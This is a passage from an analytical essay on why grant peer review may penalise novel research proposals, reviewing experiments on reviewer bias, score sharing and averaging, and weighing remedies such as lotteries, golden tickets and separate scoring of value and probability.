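Someone could accept all these findings and still think that novel proposals deserve lower scores. The evidence in favour of novelty comes from funded or published work, while reviewers have to judge every proposal they receive. The 16% advantage in citations would disappear if novel projects were 14% less likely to produce a paper. Some combinations of ideas are new only because specialists have already dismissed them. Applicants also tend to be overconfident about their projects, as Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge, so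 reviewers have good reason to discount what they promise.

Public funders also have a political reason for caution. They have to justify their spending to politicians, who may not wait 15 years for one triumph among many failures, and a funder that loses its budget cannot support any novel work. The reviewers may also be doing about as well as anyone could. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, concludes that the evidence does not show peer review to be highly ineffective, although ranking proposals reliably is especially hard at the frontier of knowledge.

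The concern about unpublished failures is serious, but there is some evidence against it. Zhuang and Acuna found that the most novel tenth of grants produced about as many papers as other grants of the same length. Novel projects could still fail more often, because a disappointing project can produce papers, but the finding makes a large difference in output less likely among funded projects. Low quality also doesn't easily explain the results of Wang and colleagues, because novel papers that were simply worse should not overtake conventional ones after a few years.

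Applicants' overconfidence justifies a limited discount. Suppose an applicant claims a 16% chance of a result worth 50, and the reviewer sensibly halves it to 8%. The project's expected value is still 4.0, more than the conventional project's 3.2. The reviewer makes a mistake only if they discount the probability and also ignore how much the result would be worth.

Azoulay and Greenblatt offer another reason to think that reviewers are too cautious, at least about risk. They argue that a funder should tolerate more risk when little is known about a line of research, because there is more to learn from trying it. But on most of their measures, NIH's penalty on risk was larger for new and early-career researchers, whose prospects are hardest to judge, and smaller for members of the national academies. Some of these differences were estimated too imprecisely to be sure of. They may also be reasonable,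 since a long record of success gives reviewers a good reason to trust someone with a risky plan.

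## Finding where the penalty enters: single judgements, shared scores and averages

Before a funder decides, reviewers usually score each proposal alone and then learn what their colleagues think of it, and the funder averages their scores. A penalty against novel work can enter at any of these stages.

A funder that keeps the scores from every stage can find out where its penalty arises. Suppose novel proposals average 6.4 and similar conventional ones 6.6 when reviewers first score them alone, then 6.0 and 6.5 after the reviewers see one another's scores. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, so most of it arose at the second stage. If novel proposals then win funding less often than conventional ones with the same average, the final decision adds a further penalty, as it did at the Novo Nordisk Foundation.

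### How uncertainty affects a first impression

People may want creative ideas and still feel uneasy about them. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, tested whether uncertainty brings out this unease. They told 28 of their 73 participants that they might win extra money in a random lottery, which had made people in a pilot study feel uncertain. The other 45 heard nothing about extra money.

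Everyone then took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from reaction times. Participants pressed keys to sort words related to creativity ("novel", "original"), practicality ("useful", "functional") and pleasant or unpleasant things ("cake", "vomit"). Someone who sorts faster when creative words share a key with unpleasant ones presumably associates creativity with bad things. Positive scores mean a bias against creativity relative to practicality. The lottery group averaged +0.15 and the others −0.23. When the researchers asked participants directly about their attitudes, the groups did not differ detectably, and participants on average rated both qualities favourably.

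In a second experiment, 140 students wrote a short essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has more than one. They then rated the creativity of a running shoe that used nanotechnology to cool the foot and prevent blisters. Those who had argued for a single solution rated it 5.06 out of 7 on average, and the others rated it 5.76. Mueller and colleagues suggest that institutions may put gatekeepers in the same state of mind by asking them to find the one best idea.

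The students' task was very different from a grant panel's, because they rated how creative the shoe was rather than deciding whether to support it. They also rated only one idea, so the essay might have lowered their ratings of an ordinary shoe just as much. The unconscious bias explains little of the result, since controlling for it shrank the difference between the groups from 0.64 to 0.56 points, or by about an eighth.

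Later experiments have had mixed results. Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, found that fear, a highly uncertain emotion, produced more implicit bias against creativity and lower creativity ratings than anger or happiness did. But *The innovation bias* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which people's hand movements revealed a preference for the more innovative of two options, such as a self-driving car over an ordinary one. It suggests that the difference may depend on how well proven an idea is, since self-driving cars exist, whereas a creative idea may be abstract and untested. Most grant proposals are closer to untested ideas, so the earlier experiments may be the better guide to them, but neither follow-up repeated the original procedure.

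### Failing to recognise originality

Reviewers who like new ideas could still mark them too low because they don't notice what is new about them. Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007), in *Idea evaluation*, asked 181 students to act as managers at an advertising agency. The students read emails from six teams planning campaigns for a health club or a spring break holiday, then rated each team's idea for originality from 1 to 5. The researchers had written the campaigns to merit a 1.5, 3 or 4.5, and three psychologists had rated them close to these targets.

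The students' ratings missed the target by an average of 1.23 points for the most original ideas, 0.83 for the middling ones and 0.91 for the least original. The errors on the most original ideas were mostly underestimates.

The scale explains some of this. A student could overrate an idea worth 4.5 by only half a point but could underrate it by 3.5, so careless ratings would tend to be too low. But the least original ideas have the same problem in reverse, since a student could underrate them by only half a point. If the scale explained everything, the errors at the two ends should be about equal. The remaining difference of 0.32 points is better evidence that originality is hard to recognise.

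It depends on the researchers being right about which ideas were original. One of the supposedly most original campaigns offered health club members discounts and gift certificates for bringing in friends, and a student could reasonably have rated that below 4.5.

Distraction may also have contributed. When the researchers added more team members and emails about timesheets and a staff picnic, the average error on the most original ideas was 1.32, compared with 1.15 without these distractions. This pattern was only marginally significant, but it fits what happened at the engineering firm, where busier panels gave less to novel proposals.

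If grant reviewers make the same mistake, novel proposals will miss marks the funder meant them to have. But they would score below conventional proposals only if reviewers also marked them down for something else.

### When doubts cancel the credit for innovation

The penalty may come from doubts about whether the project will work. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested this with 605 scientists who had reviewed for NIH or in a similar system. Each scientist read two summaries of a grant application, as though hearing them from a colleague who had read it in full. Many NIH panel members are in this position when they give their final scores. One summary described an application with no weaknesses. The other described a risky approach, an inexperienced investigator or both, assigned at random. The three versions with weaknesses had the same text about innovation and importance.

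Most reviewers gave the application with weaknesses a worse overall score. The share was 65% when the weakness was an inexperienced investigator, 79% when it was a risky approach and 88% when the application had both. The reviewers also marked each criterion separately, and the weaknesses changed how closely these marks tracked the overall score. Gallo and Schmaling's estimates imply the figures below, which show how much a one-point worse mark on a criterion multiplied the odds of a worse overall score. A value near 1 means that the mark made almost no difference.

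| Criterion | No weaknesses | Inexperienced investigator | Risky approach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Innovation | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Approach | 3.3 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

When the application had no weaknesses, reviewers who thought it more innovative gave it a better overall score. When it had any weakness, their opinion of its innovation hardly affected the score, but their opinion of its importance still affected it a good deal unless both weaknesses were present.

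This could produce a novelty penalty even if reviewers don't dislike novelty. If an unusual idea usually requires an untested method, reviewers take off marks for the method and no longer give any for the innovation that should make up for it. Doubts about feasibility did account for part of the penalty in the medical school contest.

The experiment gives only indirect support for this, because Gallo and Schmaling did not vary how innovative the application was. Innovation marks differed because reviewers judged much the same text differently. The finding that risks predicted scores better than strengths is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers varied the risks but not the strengths.

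The summary also described the risks more specifically than the benefit. It said that if the first set of experiments revealed serious side effects, the team could not complete the rest, but it described the benefit only as a "high potential for translational impact". Gallo and Schmaling acknowledge that reviewers may have given more weight to the risks because they knew more about them. Real proposals for novel work may have the same imbalance, since it is easier to describe how an experiment could fail than what an unprecedented result would be worth.

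Reviewers' tolerance for risk, as measured by a personality questionnaire, did not predict their overall scores. A funder hoping to solve the problem by recruiting bolder reviewers would at least need a better way to identify them.

### Seeing what other reviewers thought

Reviewers often change their scores when they learn what others gave. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested whether seeing lower scores moves reviewers further than seeing higher ones. They ran experiments inside two grant competitions at an American medical school. In the first, entrants proposed health problems that computing could help solve, for prizes of up to $1,000. The second awarded up to $50,000 each to five projects on microbes in the human body. Altogether, 369 evaluators gave 761 reviews of 97 proposals.

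An evaluator first scored a proposal alone, on a scale of 1 to 8 in the first competition and 1 to 9 in the second. The screen then showed a range of scores, such as 2–5, that the researchers had made up but attributed to other reviewers, and the evaluator could revise their own score. In the first competition, the made-up scores were always higher or lower than the evaluator's own. In the second, the range was randomly 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, so some evaluators saw a range that included their own score. In 38 reviews, the evaluator saw only their own score again, and none changed it.

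Compared with evaluators who saw a range around their own score, those who saw lower scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

That comparison has a weakness, because evaluators who started near either end of the scale could see scores on only one side of their own. In the first competition, everyone who started at 7 or 8 saw lower scores, and everyone who started at 1 or 2 saw higher ones. People who score a proposal highly may be more willing to change their minds than people who score it low. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with evaluators who had started in the middle of the scale and could have seen either lower or higher scores.

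| Reviews compared | Fall after lower scores | Rise after higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews with invented scores | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Middle starting scores only | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| The same, holding the starting score constant | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| The same, also comparing each evaluator with themselves | 0.91 | 0.51 |

In the second row, the gap is 0.06 points and could easily be due to chance. In the last row it is 0.40, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so that gap is only borderline significant. Lower scores always had the larger effect, which makes some asymmetry likely, but the headline figures probably exaggerate it.

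Evaluators in the second competition also explained their decisions. After seeing lower scores, they mostly wrote about the proposal, particularly its faults. One lowered a score from 5 to 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, and commented that the applicants had not explained how they would control for a factor that might distort their results. After seeing scores like their own or higher, evaluators more often wrote that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with the others. Evaluators seem to have gone back to look for problems after seeing low scores, though they may have thought of some of these justifications after deciding to change their score.

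An evaluator who sees a colleague's low score may have good reason to look again, because the colleague may know something the evaluator doesn't. In the medical school contest of 2010, the reviewers closest to a topic gave the lowest scores. But in Lane and colleagues' experiments, evaluators were reacting to scores that contained no information about the proposal.

To estimate the practical effect, the researchers selected 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match the other evaluators' real scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25% of these reviews and raised them in 9%. Four of the ten leading proposals in the first competition and two of the five in the second lost their places. This 40% turnover amounts to only six proposals. The rankings also averaged just over two reviews per proposal, so one person's change of mind could move a proposal a long way.

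Lane and colleagues infer that sharing scores makes funding more conservative, by which they mean it favours proposals with few weaknesses over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses. They did not vary novelty, and say they did not measure risk directly. If sharing lowered every proposal's score by the same amount, the same proposals would win. Sharing puts novel work at a disadvantage only if the reviewers of novel proposals have more low scores to react to, which would happen if novel proposals divided reviewers more than other proposals did.

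### Whether novel work divides reviewers

In 2024, Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot published five studies of how novelty affects agreement among evaluators. The University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes one that used 1,088 business ideas pitched to investors on the television show *Shark Tank*. One group rated how novel the ideas were. Another group rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250 least novel, and disagreed more about the most novel ones. The researchers found the same pattern in 523 evaluations of Sundance festival films by an audience that included critics and people in the industry. According to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024), they also tested abstract art and unusual sandwiches.

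Johnson's explanation is that people judge something new by comparing it with something they know, and they don't all choose the same comparison. As an army officer in Afghanistan, Johnson saw this after proposing that soldiers leave their armoured vehicles and look for buried bombs on foot. Some colleagues thought the idea was brilliant, and others doubted that Johnson would survive two weeks. The sceptics were thinking of Iraq, where bombs were easier to detect with equipment from inside a vehicle.

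Swift, in *We already knew there's a bias against creativity*, reports that people then tended to see the disagreement as a bad sign and became less willing to invest in the idea. If both steps occur in grant review, novel proposals will get mixed reviews, and decision-makers will hold those reviews against them.

But studies of scientists have not found the first step, greater disagreement about novel work. In the medical school contest, Boudreau and colleagues found that scores were slightly less spread out for novel proposals. Allowing for the uncertainty in their estimate, scores for the most novel proposals could have been at most about 12% more spread out than those for the least novel. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues also found that reviewers for biology and physics journals disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about less novel ones.

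Several things may explain the difference. Scientists in one field have similar training and read the same literature, so they may compare a new proposal with the same earlier work. They also answer set questions, whereas an audience member can like a film for any reason. Johnson recommends giving evaluators common criteria for this reason.

The studies also measured novelty differently. Participants in the *Shark Tank* study rated novelty themselves, and they may have called a pitch novel when they found it hard to categorise. People would disagree about such a pitch almost by definition. The studies of scientists counted unusual pairs of keywords or references, which can appear in a proposal that every reviewer understands in the same way. The *Shark Tank* study also left out the middle half of the pitches, which makes a difference easier to detect.

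Grant reviewers may disagree more about risk than about novelty. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers disagreed more about the applications with weaknesses, but this is partly because the application with no weaknesses scored close to the best possible mark, which left little room for scores to differ.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and measured how far each score was from the average for its application. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3% of the variation in this distance. Differences between applications explained 24%, so some applications may be inherently more divisive. Some of that 24% is arithmetic, however, because when an application has two reviewers, their scores are always equally far from the average.

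Disagreement was also about 15% higher among reviews by outside experts than among other reviews, which Hesselberg and colleagues had not expected. If shared knowledge produces agreement, these hand-picked specialists should have agreed more. The researchers did not test whether novelty explains why some applications divide reviewers.

The studies of scientists are more relevant to grant review than those of films and sandwiches. They suggest that a funder should not assume its most divisive proposals are its most novel ones. They also weaken the case that sharing scores hurts novel proposals in particular, although a funder whose reviewers come from very different fields might get results closer to Johnson and Proudfoot's.

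### What an average leaves out

The last stage is to combine the scores, which most funders do by averaging them. A proposal that every reviewer quite likes can then get the same score as one that some love and others dislike. Averaging doesn't penalise disagreement, but it doesn't reward it either, which matters if strong support from a few reviewers is a sign of unusual promise.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked whether scientists would combine scores in the same way. They recruited 313 biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants and asked them to act as the official who chooses what to fund. Each participant ranked four projects in each of four rounds. The titles and abstracts came from real NIH grants, but Carson and colleagues invented the 30 reviewer scores for each project. Participants saw all 30 scores, their average and a measure of their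 spread.

The participants cared most about the average, but they also preferred projects that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. On a scale where 9 is best, their preferences amount to:

adjusted score = average + 0.1 × variance

Suppose four reviewers score one proposal 7, 7, 7 and 7, and another 9, 9, 4 and 4. The first averages 7 with no variance. The second averages 6.5, and each score is 2.5 points from that average, so the variance is 2.5² = 6.25.

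| | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9, 9, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 6.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 6.25 |
| Adjusted score | 7 | 6.5 + 0.625 = 7.125 |

The first proposal has the higher plain average, but the second has the higher adjusted score. The result is close, since the ranking changes only if the weight on variance is above 0.08 (0.5/6.25). Given Carson and colleagues' standard errors, the true weight could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.16, so their participants might not have chosen the second proposal.

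The order of the stages also matters. Suppose the four reviewers of the second proposal see one another's scores first, and react as the evaluators in Lane and colleagues' full sample did. The two who gave 9 come down to 8.24, and the two who gave 4 go up to 4.45. The average falls only slightly, from 6.5 to about 6.35. But the variance falls from 6.25 to about 3.6, so the adjusted score drops to 6.7 and the first proposal wins on either method. Once reviewers have moved towards one another, a funder can no longer see how much they originally disagreed. In Lane and colleagues' experiments, the average spread of scores fell by 12% in the first competition and 17% in the second.

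A strict cutoff also leaves less room for disagreement, because scores cannot go above 9. On a scale from 1 to 9, the largest possible variance for a proposal with average m is:

(9 − m) × (m − 1)

This is 13.75 at an average of 6.5 but only 3.75 at an average of 8.5. If a funder accepts only proposals that average 8.5 or more, nearly every reviewer of a winning proposal must have liked it.

The preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about was stronger among participants whose own research was close to the project, and nearly absent among those furthest away. Experts can evidently score work near their own harshly, as they did in the medical school contest, and still be willing to back such work when other reviewers disagree about it.

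The researchers also asked another 250 scientists to choose four projects out of ten and then give one up because of a budget cut. The project they gave up tended to have more variance than the three they kept. When they could add a fifth project instead, variance had no detectable effect on their choice.

Participants gave low and high scores about equal weight. Replacing a score of 5 with a 1 hurt a project about as much as replacing it with a 9 helped. This differs from Lane and colleagues' main result, perhaps because the tasks were different. Their evaluators had to reconsider their own opinion after seeing that others were more critical, while the participants here saw other people's scores and had no earlier judgement to defend.

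To see how much the preference for variance would matter, Carson and colleagues applied it to scores from their own experiment, Lane and colleagues' two competitions and a simulated NIH panel. When they used the preferences of all participants, funding decisions changed for 4% to 6% of projects, depending on how many the funder could support. With the preferences of the participants closest to the topic, the figure was about 10%, and in some cases 20%. The researchers describe these percentages both as shares of all projects and as shares of funded ones, which differ greatly when few projects win. If a funder supports 10 proposals out of 100, a change for 5% of all projects means that two or three of the ten awards go to someone else, whereas a change for 5% of funded projects would usually affect one award or none.

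Many of the changes would be between proposals that were almost tied. In the simulated panel, five proposals averaged 7. The one with a variance of 4.7 would move to the top of this group, the three with a variance of 1 would stay tied, and the one with a variance of 0.7 would drop just below them.

The choices in this experiment were hypothetical, with no money at stake, and only about 9% of invited scientists completed either study. Participants also saw 30 scores per project, enough to show a real division of opinion. The variance of three or four scores depends heavily on who happened to review the proposal, so two enthusiasts and two sceptics might reflect a deep split in the field or just the chance selection of reviewers.

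The results also do not show that divisive projects turn out better. The invented scores were unrelated to the quality or novelty of the abstracts, and Carson and colleagues could not compare real scores with later results because NIH does not release individual scores to researchers. If novel proposals divide scientists no more than other proposals do, extra credit for disagreement would help controversial proposals but do little for novel ones.

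## Changing the review process

A remedy can help only if it changes the stage of review where the penalty arises. For instance, hiding reviewers' scores from one another does nothing about doubts they formed while reading the proposal alone.

There is little evidence for most remedies. Researchers have run randomised trials of reviewer training and compared panel discussion with simple averaging of scores, but they did not measure the effect on novel proposals. Several funders use golden tickets or lotteries without having tested whether these lead to better research.

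### Coaching reviewers and showing them a novelty score

Training seems to change little. Boudreau describes two trials at an emergency medicine journal, in which editors sent feedback to reviewers whose earlier reports they had rated as mediocre or poor. Ratings of these reviewers' later reports changed by −0.13 and +0.06 on a 5-point scale, compared with +0.16 and +0.12 for reviewers who got no feedback. The journal later had some of its best reviewers mentor newcomers through their first three reports. The mentored reviewers' reports averaged 3.5, and other newcomers' 3.4. Intensive mentoring did no better than a short note, though the trials were small and the first ended with only 35 reviewers.

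Editors were rating the general quality of reports, so coaching aimed at one specific error might work better. For example, a funder could show reviewers past proposals that a panel had misread. Boudreau suspects that training fails because uncertain research is hard to predict and instruction can't help much with that. If so, coaching will help least with the most novel work.

A funder could also show reviewers a novelty percentile for each proposal, along with the closest earlier papers. None of the training experiments that Boudreau describes did this, but it would be cheap to test. The funder would show the percentile to a random half of each proposal's reviewers and estimate:

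score = proposal's general level + reviewer's generosity + κ × shown + λ × (shown × novelty)

Here "shown" is 1 for reviewers who saw the percentile and 0 for the rest. If λ is positive, seeing the percentile reduced the novelty penalty. Both halves read the same proposals, so hidden differences in proposal quality can't explain the result.

Reviewers may treat the percentile as a verdict. In Lane and colleagues' study, evaluators moved their scores towards ones the researchers had made up, so a percentile inflated by one odd keyword could influence reviewers too. It might also deter cautious reviewers from proposals they would otherwise have liked.

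### Scoring value and probability separately

If reviewers let doubts about feasibility cancel the credit for a large payoff, the funder can ask about each separately. Stephan and Franzoni propose that reviewers estimate how valuable each possible outcome would be (u) and how likely it is (P), including useful findings outside the project's main aim. Reviewers would give no overall score. The funder would calculate it:

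expected value = u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + …

It matters that the funder does the calculation, because at the drug company that Krieger and Nanda studied, employees scored potential and feasibility separately but still gave less money to the bold projects than the company's formula implied.

The formula in Stephan and Franzoni's essay adds a term, (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂, for the case in which both outcomes occur. If P₁ and P₂ are each outcome's overall probability, the simple sum u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ already covers that case. Funders should use the simple sum. For a project with an 8% chance of a result worth 30 and a 10% chance of a side finding worth 10, it gives 3.4, and the added term raises that to 3.72.

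*Bias in Grant Peer Review* (Bento, 2025) is the registration of a field experiment and describes a design with 133 proposals and four reviewers for each. Three reviewers use the funder's standard form. The fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes and gives each a value from 0 to 10 and a probability, then completes the standard form without being able to go back. The registration dates from autumn 2025, when the trial was still running, and contains no results.

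Three features of the design will affect what the trial can show:

- The last reviewer to enter the experiment for each proposal gets the new form. Late reviewers may be busier or less interested than early ones, so the form may not be the only difference.
- The researchers plan to compare a ranking based on three reviewers with one based on a single reviewer. The single scores will be noisier, so the rankings would differ even if the new form had no effect.
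- The value scale stops at 10. A project with an 8% chance of success can therefore earn at most 0.8 for its main outcome, less than a project certain to produce something worth 1. A funder looking for long shots needs a scale that goes much higher.

Reviewers who list more outcomes will tend to give higher totals, so a funder should set the number of outcomes in advance. The method still relies on reviewers to guess small probabilities, which they may do badly.

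### Fixing scores before reviewers confer

The funder can make reviewers' first scores final if the gap between novel and conventional proposals grows after reviewers see one another's scores. People usually object that discussion corrects mistakes. Boudreau describes a 2012 experiment at the Academy of Finland that tested whether discussion makes results more consistent. The researchers randomly divided 30 reviewers into two panels with matched expertise, and both panels assessed the same 65 proposals on a 6-point scale.

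| | Scores agreed in discussion | Average of two initial scores |
|---|---|---|
| Panels differed by 2 points or more | 26% | 14% |
| Panels agreed on whether to fund | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Averages are less extreme than single scores, which explains some of the difference in the first row. But discussion was no better on any of these measures, and it lowered scores on average. The experiment did not examine novelty or test which scores were more accurate.

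If first scores are final, reviewers can't correct a score that was based on a misreading. A compromise is to let reviewers ask factual questions before they score, and afterwards allow changes only when someone identifies a specific error. The funder should keep the original and revised scores so that it can check whether the changes hurt novel proposals.

Independent scoring won't help if panels still pass over novel proposals, as they did at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. That foundation is also the partner in a larger project led by Stephan and Franzoni. The Sloan Foundation (2021), which gave the project $725,614, says it has three parts. The first compares past reviewers' judgements with what later happened. The second gives the same proposals to panels with different decision rules and different mixes of race and gender. In the third, a small group of foundations chooses some winners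 at random from proposals that meet a basic standard.

The panel experiments could show directly whether changing the decision rule removes the penalty, but their results do not appear to be public yet. The published results come mainly from the foundation's past records.

### Letting one reviewer champion a proposal

A golden ticket lets a reviewer choose one proposal for funding even if the rest of the panel disagrees. It is meant for proposals with one strong supporter whose high score is diluted when the panel's scores are averaged. Such cases are common. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites Swiss data in which 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who rated them above the funding line.

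The Danish foundation Villum has used tickets since 2017. Stephan and Franzoni report that about half of the proposals it funded through tickets would have been rejected on their scores alone, as would all of those funded through tickets at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation. Tickets therefore change which proposals get funded, but it is harder to tell whether they pick better projects, partly because Villum also hid applicants' names from reviewers.

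Wang simulated tickets on 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected, and used later citations to compare ways of choosing extra papers. One rule, meant to find papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer, ranked papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after removing the part of the gap predictable from the average score and number of reviewers. Another rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. When the number of extra places was 10% of the number of accepted papers, the papers with the highest averages were 7.75 percentile points higher in citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The first rule did about as well as a lottery among all the rejected papers.

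That comparison is a somewhat unfair test of tickets, since a reviewer would probably not use one on a paper everyone else considered hopeless. A closer test compared pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, the difference was just 0.17 percentile points (−2.60 to 2.76), so one high score apparently added no useful information.

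However, Wang counted only two or three years of citations, and the most novel papers often take longer to gain recognition. Wang also couldn't verify a citation record for about 30% of the rejected papers. The study measured average citations, whereas funders adopt tickets in the hope of funding rare breakthroughs. A reviewer with only one ticket may also draw on knowledge that the scores don't capture.

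Golden tickets depend on a reviewer's high opinion of a proposal, and there is evidence that such opinions are often too optimistic. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from the Novo Nordisk Foundation's records. Scores from reviewers who knew the topic well predicted how funded projects turned out, but other reviewers' scores did not. The experts' low scores were accurate, but their high scores had large errors, mostly because they expected too much. A preference for novel research did not seem to explain these errors.

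Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that the timing of the ticket also matters. Reviewers who must use it before the discussion may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. If they use it afterwards, they know where it is needed but may be reluctant to defy their colleagues. Feliciani suggests asking for a written justification, and warns that a funder may need many years to collect enough cases to judge the results. According to Wang, the National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request.

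### Drawing lots near the cutoff

Lotteries suit funders whose reviewers cannot reliably rank proposals near the cutoff. Wang cites an Australian study estimating that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers.

Many funders, including the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council, set a minimum standard and draw at random from everything above it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this method can fund a proposal clearly weaker than one it rejects. The alternative is to fund the clear winners, reject the clear losers and draw at random from the rest. Stephan and Franzoni report that the Swiss National Science Foundation does this for postdoctoral scholarships.

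Suppose a funder with ten awards funds its top five proposals outright and draws the other five winners by lottery from the next 15. If reviewers ranked three novel proposals last among those 15, a strict ranking would fund none of them, but the lottery would fund one on average. A novel proposal ranked 21st would still have no chance, so the lottery removes the effect of the penalty only among proposals that reach the draw.

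A draw would also stop panels from favouring conventional proposals when scores are equal. The Scientist's *Q&A* reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation planned a three-year partial lottery for grants that make up about 10% of its research project funding, to try to reduce bias. No published evaluation appears to show whether this or any other funder's lottery has led to more novel or more successful research.

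Unlike other remedies, a lottery chooses among the proposals in the draw by chance alone, so a funder can follow both winners and losers and measure what its money achieved. The funder can also compare the novel and conventional winners without worrying that someone picked them for unrecorded reasons.

### Separate programmes for risky work

A funder can set aside money for unusual projects and judge them by different rules. NIH's Pioneer Awards do not require preliminary data and provide $700,000 a year for five years. But Stephan and Franzoni report that NIH makes only about seven awards a year, or between 0.1% and 0.15% of its spending on outside research. About 5% of applicants succeed, which may discourage others from applying. NIH's evaluations have mostly studied how the programme runs, not what the research achieved.

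The European Research Council's results show that a mission to fund bold research does not guarantee that bold proposals will be chosen. A separate programme for novel proposals needs different criteria and reviewers who apply them. It could also make ordinary panels less willing to fund novel proposals, if they decide that these are now the separate programme's responsibility.

Funding after the grant ends also matters. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012) note in *NIH Peer Review* that Pioneer Awards are not renewable, so recipients soon have to compete for ordinary grants again. NIH's older MERIT awards offer extra years of funding, but they go to researchers who have already received top scores under the usual criteria.

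### Longer funding and tolerance for early failure

Some of the caution in science arises before review, when researchers decide what to propose. Azoulay and colleagues studied this by comparing NIH with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit that funds people instead of projects. The institute's awards lasted five years, it usually renewed them at least once, and researchers could change direction when an idea failed. A typical NIH grant lasted three years, paid for a defined project and was harder to renew after a failure.

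The researchers matched HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who worked in the same subfields, had won prestigious early-career prizes and looked similar on the factors HHMI considers. The two groups' output of highly cited papers (the top 5%) followed similar trends before the appointments and stayed similar for three years afterwards. The HHMI group pulled ahead only after four or five years. HHMI investigators also used more novel keywords. They had more failures too, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment.

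HHMI investigators had both more successes and more failures, as one would expect if they were taking more risks. But the 35% is based on counts, so some of it could come from publishing more papers. HHMI also chose its investigators for their promise, and may have noticed qualities that the matching missed. The comparison cannot separate the effects of longer funding, better feedback and freedom to change direction. Azoulay and colleagues add that the approach may not work as well for scientists in general, and that a public agency has to spread its money more widely.

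They also recount that in 1980 NIH reviewers told the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of three projects, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all the effort into it anyway. The method worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. This case shows that letting researchers redirect their funds can undo a reviewer's mistake, though one success cannot show how often such risky projects succeed.

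In *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, Azoulay (2023) proposed experiments that could separate these effects. In one, NIH would extend the funding of randomly chosen grantees by one to five years. In another, it would tell randomly chosen grantees at the outset that their renewal applications must not contain preliminary data, so that they could start something bolder. Given the HHMI results, a funder should wait at least five years before judging such a programme.

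### When applicants learn what earns points

Giving extra points for measured novelty is the most obvious remedy, but also the easiest to exploit. In the voice-recording proposal, 6 of the 66 keyword pairs (9.1%) were unseen. Adding a minor aim from an unrelated field might give the proposal a thirteenth keyword that has never appeared with the other 12. Then 18 of the 78 pairs (23.1%) would be unseen, although the main idea would be the same. Measures based on references are no safer, since one unexpected citation can raise the novelty score in the same way.

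Applicants would learn such tricks quickly, and the measure would then stop tracking real novelty. Using the measure to audit decisions is safer than using it to make them. If a funder does reward novelty, it should ask people to confirm that the central idea is new, and keep a second measure that plays no part in awards. If proposals become more novel on the first measure but not on the second, applicants are probably gaming the first.

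A quota can lead a funder to support too many novel proposals or too few. Suppose conventional proposals need a score of 7 to win, and the funder has good evidence that reviewers underrate the most novel ones by 0.7 points. It should then fund novel proposals that score 6.3 or more. If a quota forces it to accept one that scores 5.5, that proposal deserves only 6.2 and takes money from a conventional one worth about 7. In a year with many good novel proposals, the same quota might be too small. Lowering the cutoff by the estimated bias avoids both errors, but only if the estimate is sound and the adjustment applies only where reviewers underrate proposals.

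### Matching the remedy to the cause

A funder should first find out where its penalty arises, then change one thing at a time in randomly chosen panels. Azoulay and colleagues recommended this kind of trial to NIH in 2012.

| What the funder finds | What to try | Evidence so far | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers working alone mark novel proposals down for feasibility | Score value and probability separately, and calculate the total | Field trial registered in 2025, no results yet | Poor guesses, or a scale too short for large payoffs |
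| Reviewers misread novel proposals | Let applicants correct factual errors, and add a reviewer who knows the unfamiliar part | Untested for novelty; general training had little effect | Close experts may be harsher |
| The gap grows once reviewers see others' scores | Make independent scores final | Discussion added no reliability in one experiment | Misreadings go uncorrected |
| Panels pass over novel proposals with equal scores | Follow the scores, and draw lots between near-ties | Several funders use lotteries, but their effect on research is unknown | Novel proposals below the group get no help |
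| Proposals with one strong supporter keep losing | A few golden tickets, with written reasons | They change who wins; a simulation found no benefit | Overconfident supporters |
| Few researchers submit novel proposals | Longer, renewable funding with freedom to change direction | More successes and failures at HHMI, but no randomised test | Costly, and slow to show results |
| Novel projects are worth less on average, but the funder wants breakthroughs | A separate budget with its own criteria | Little evidence on outcomes | Reviewers apply the usual standards anyway |
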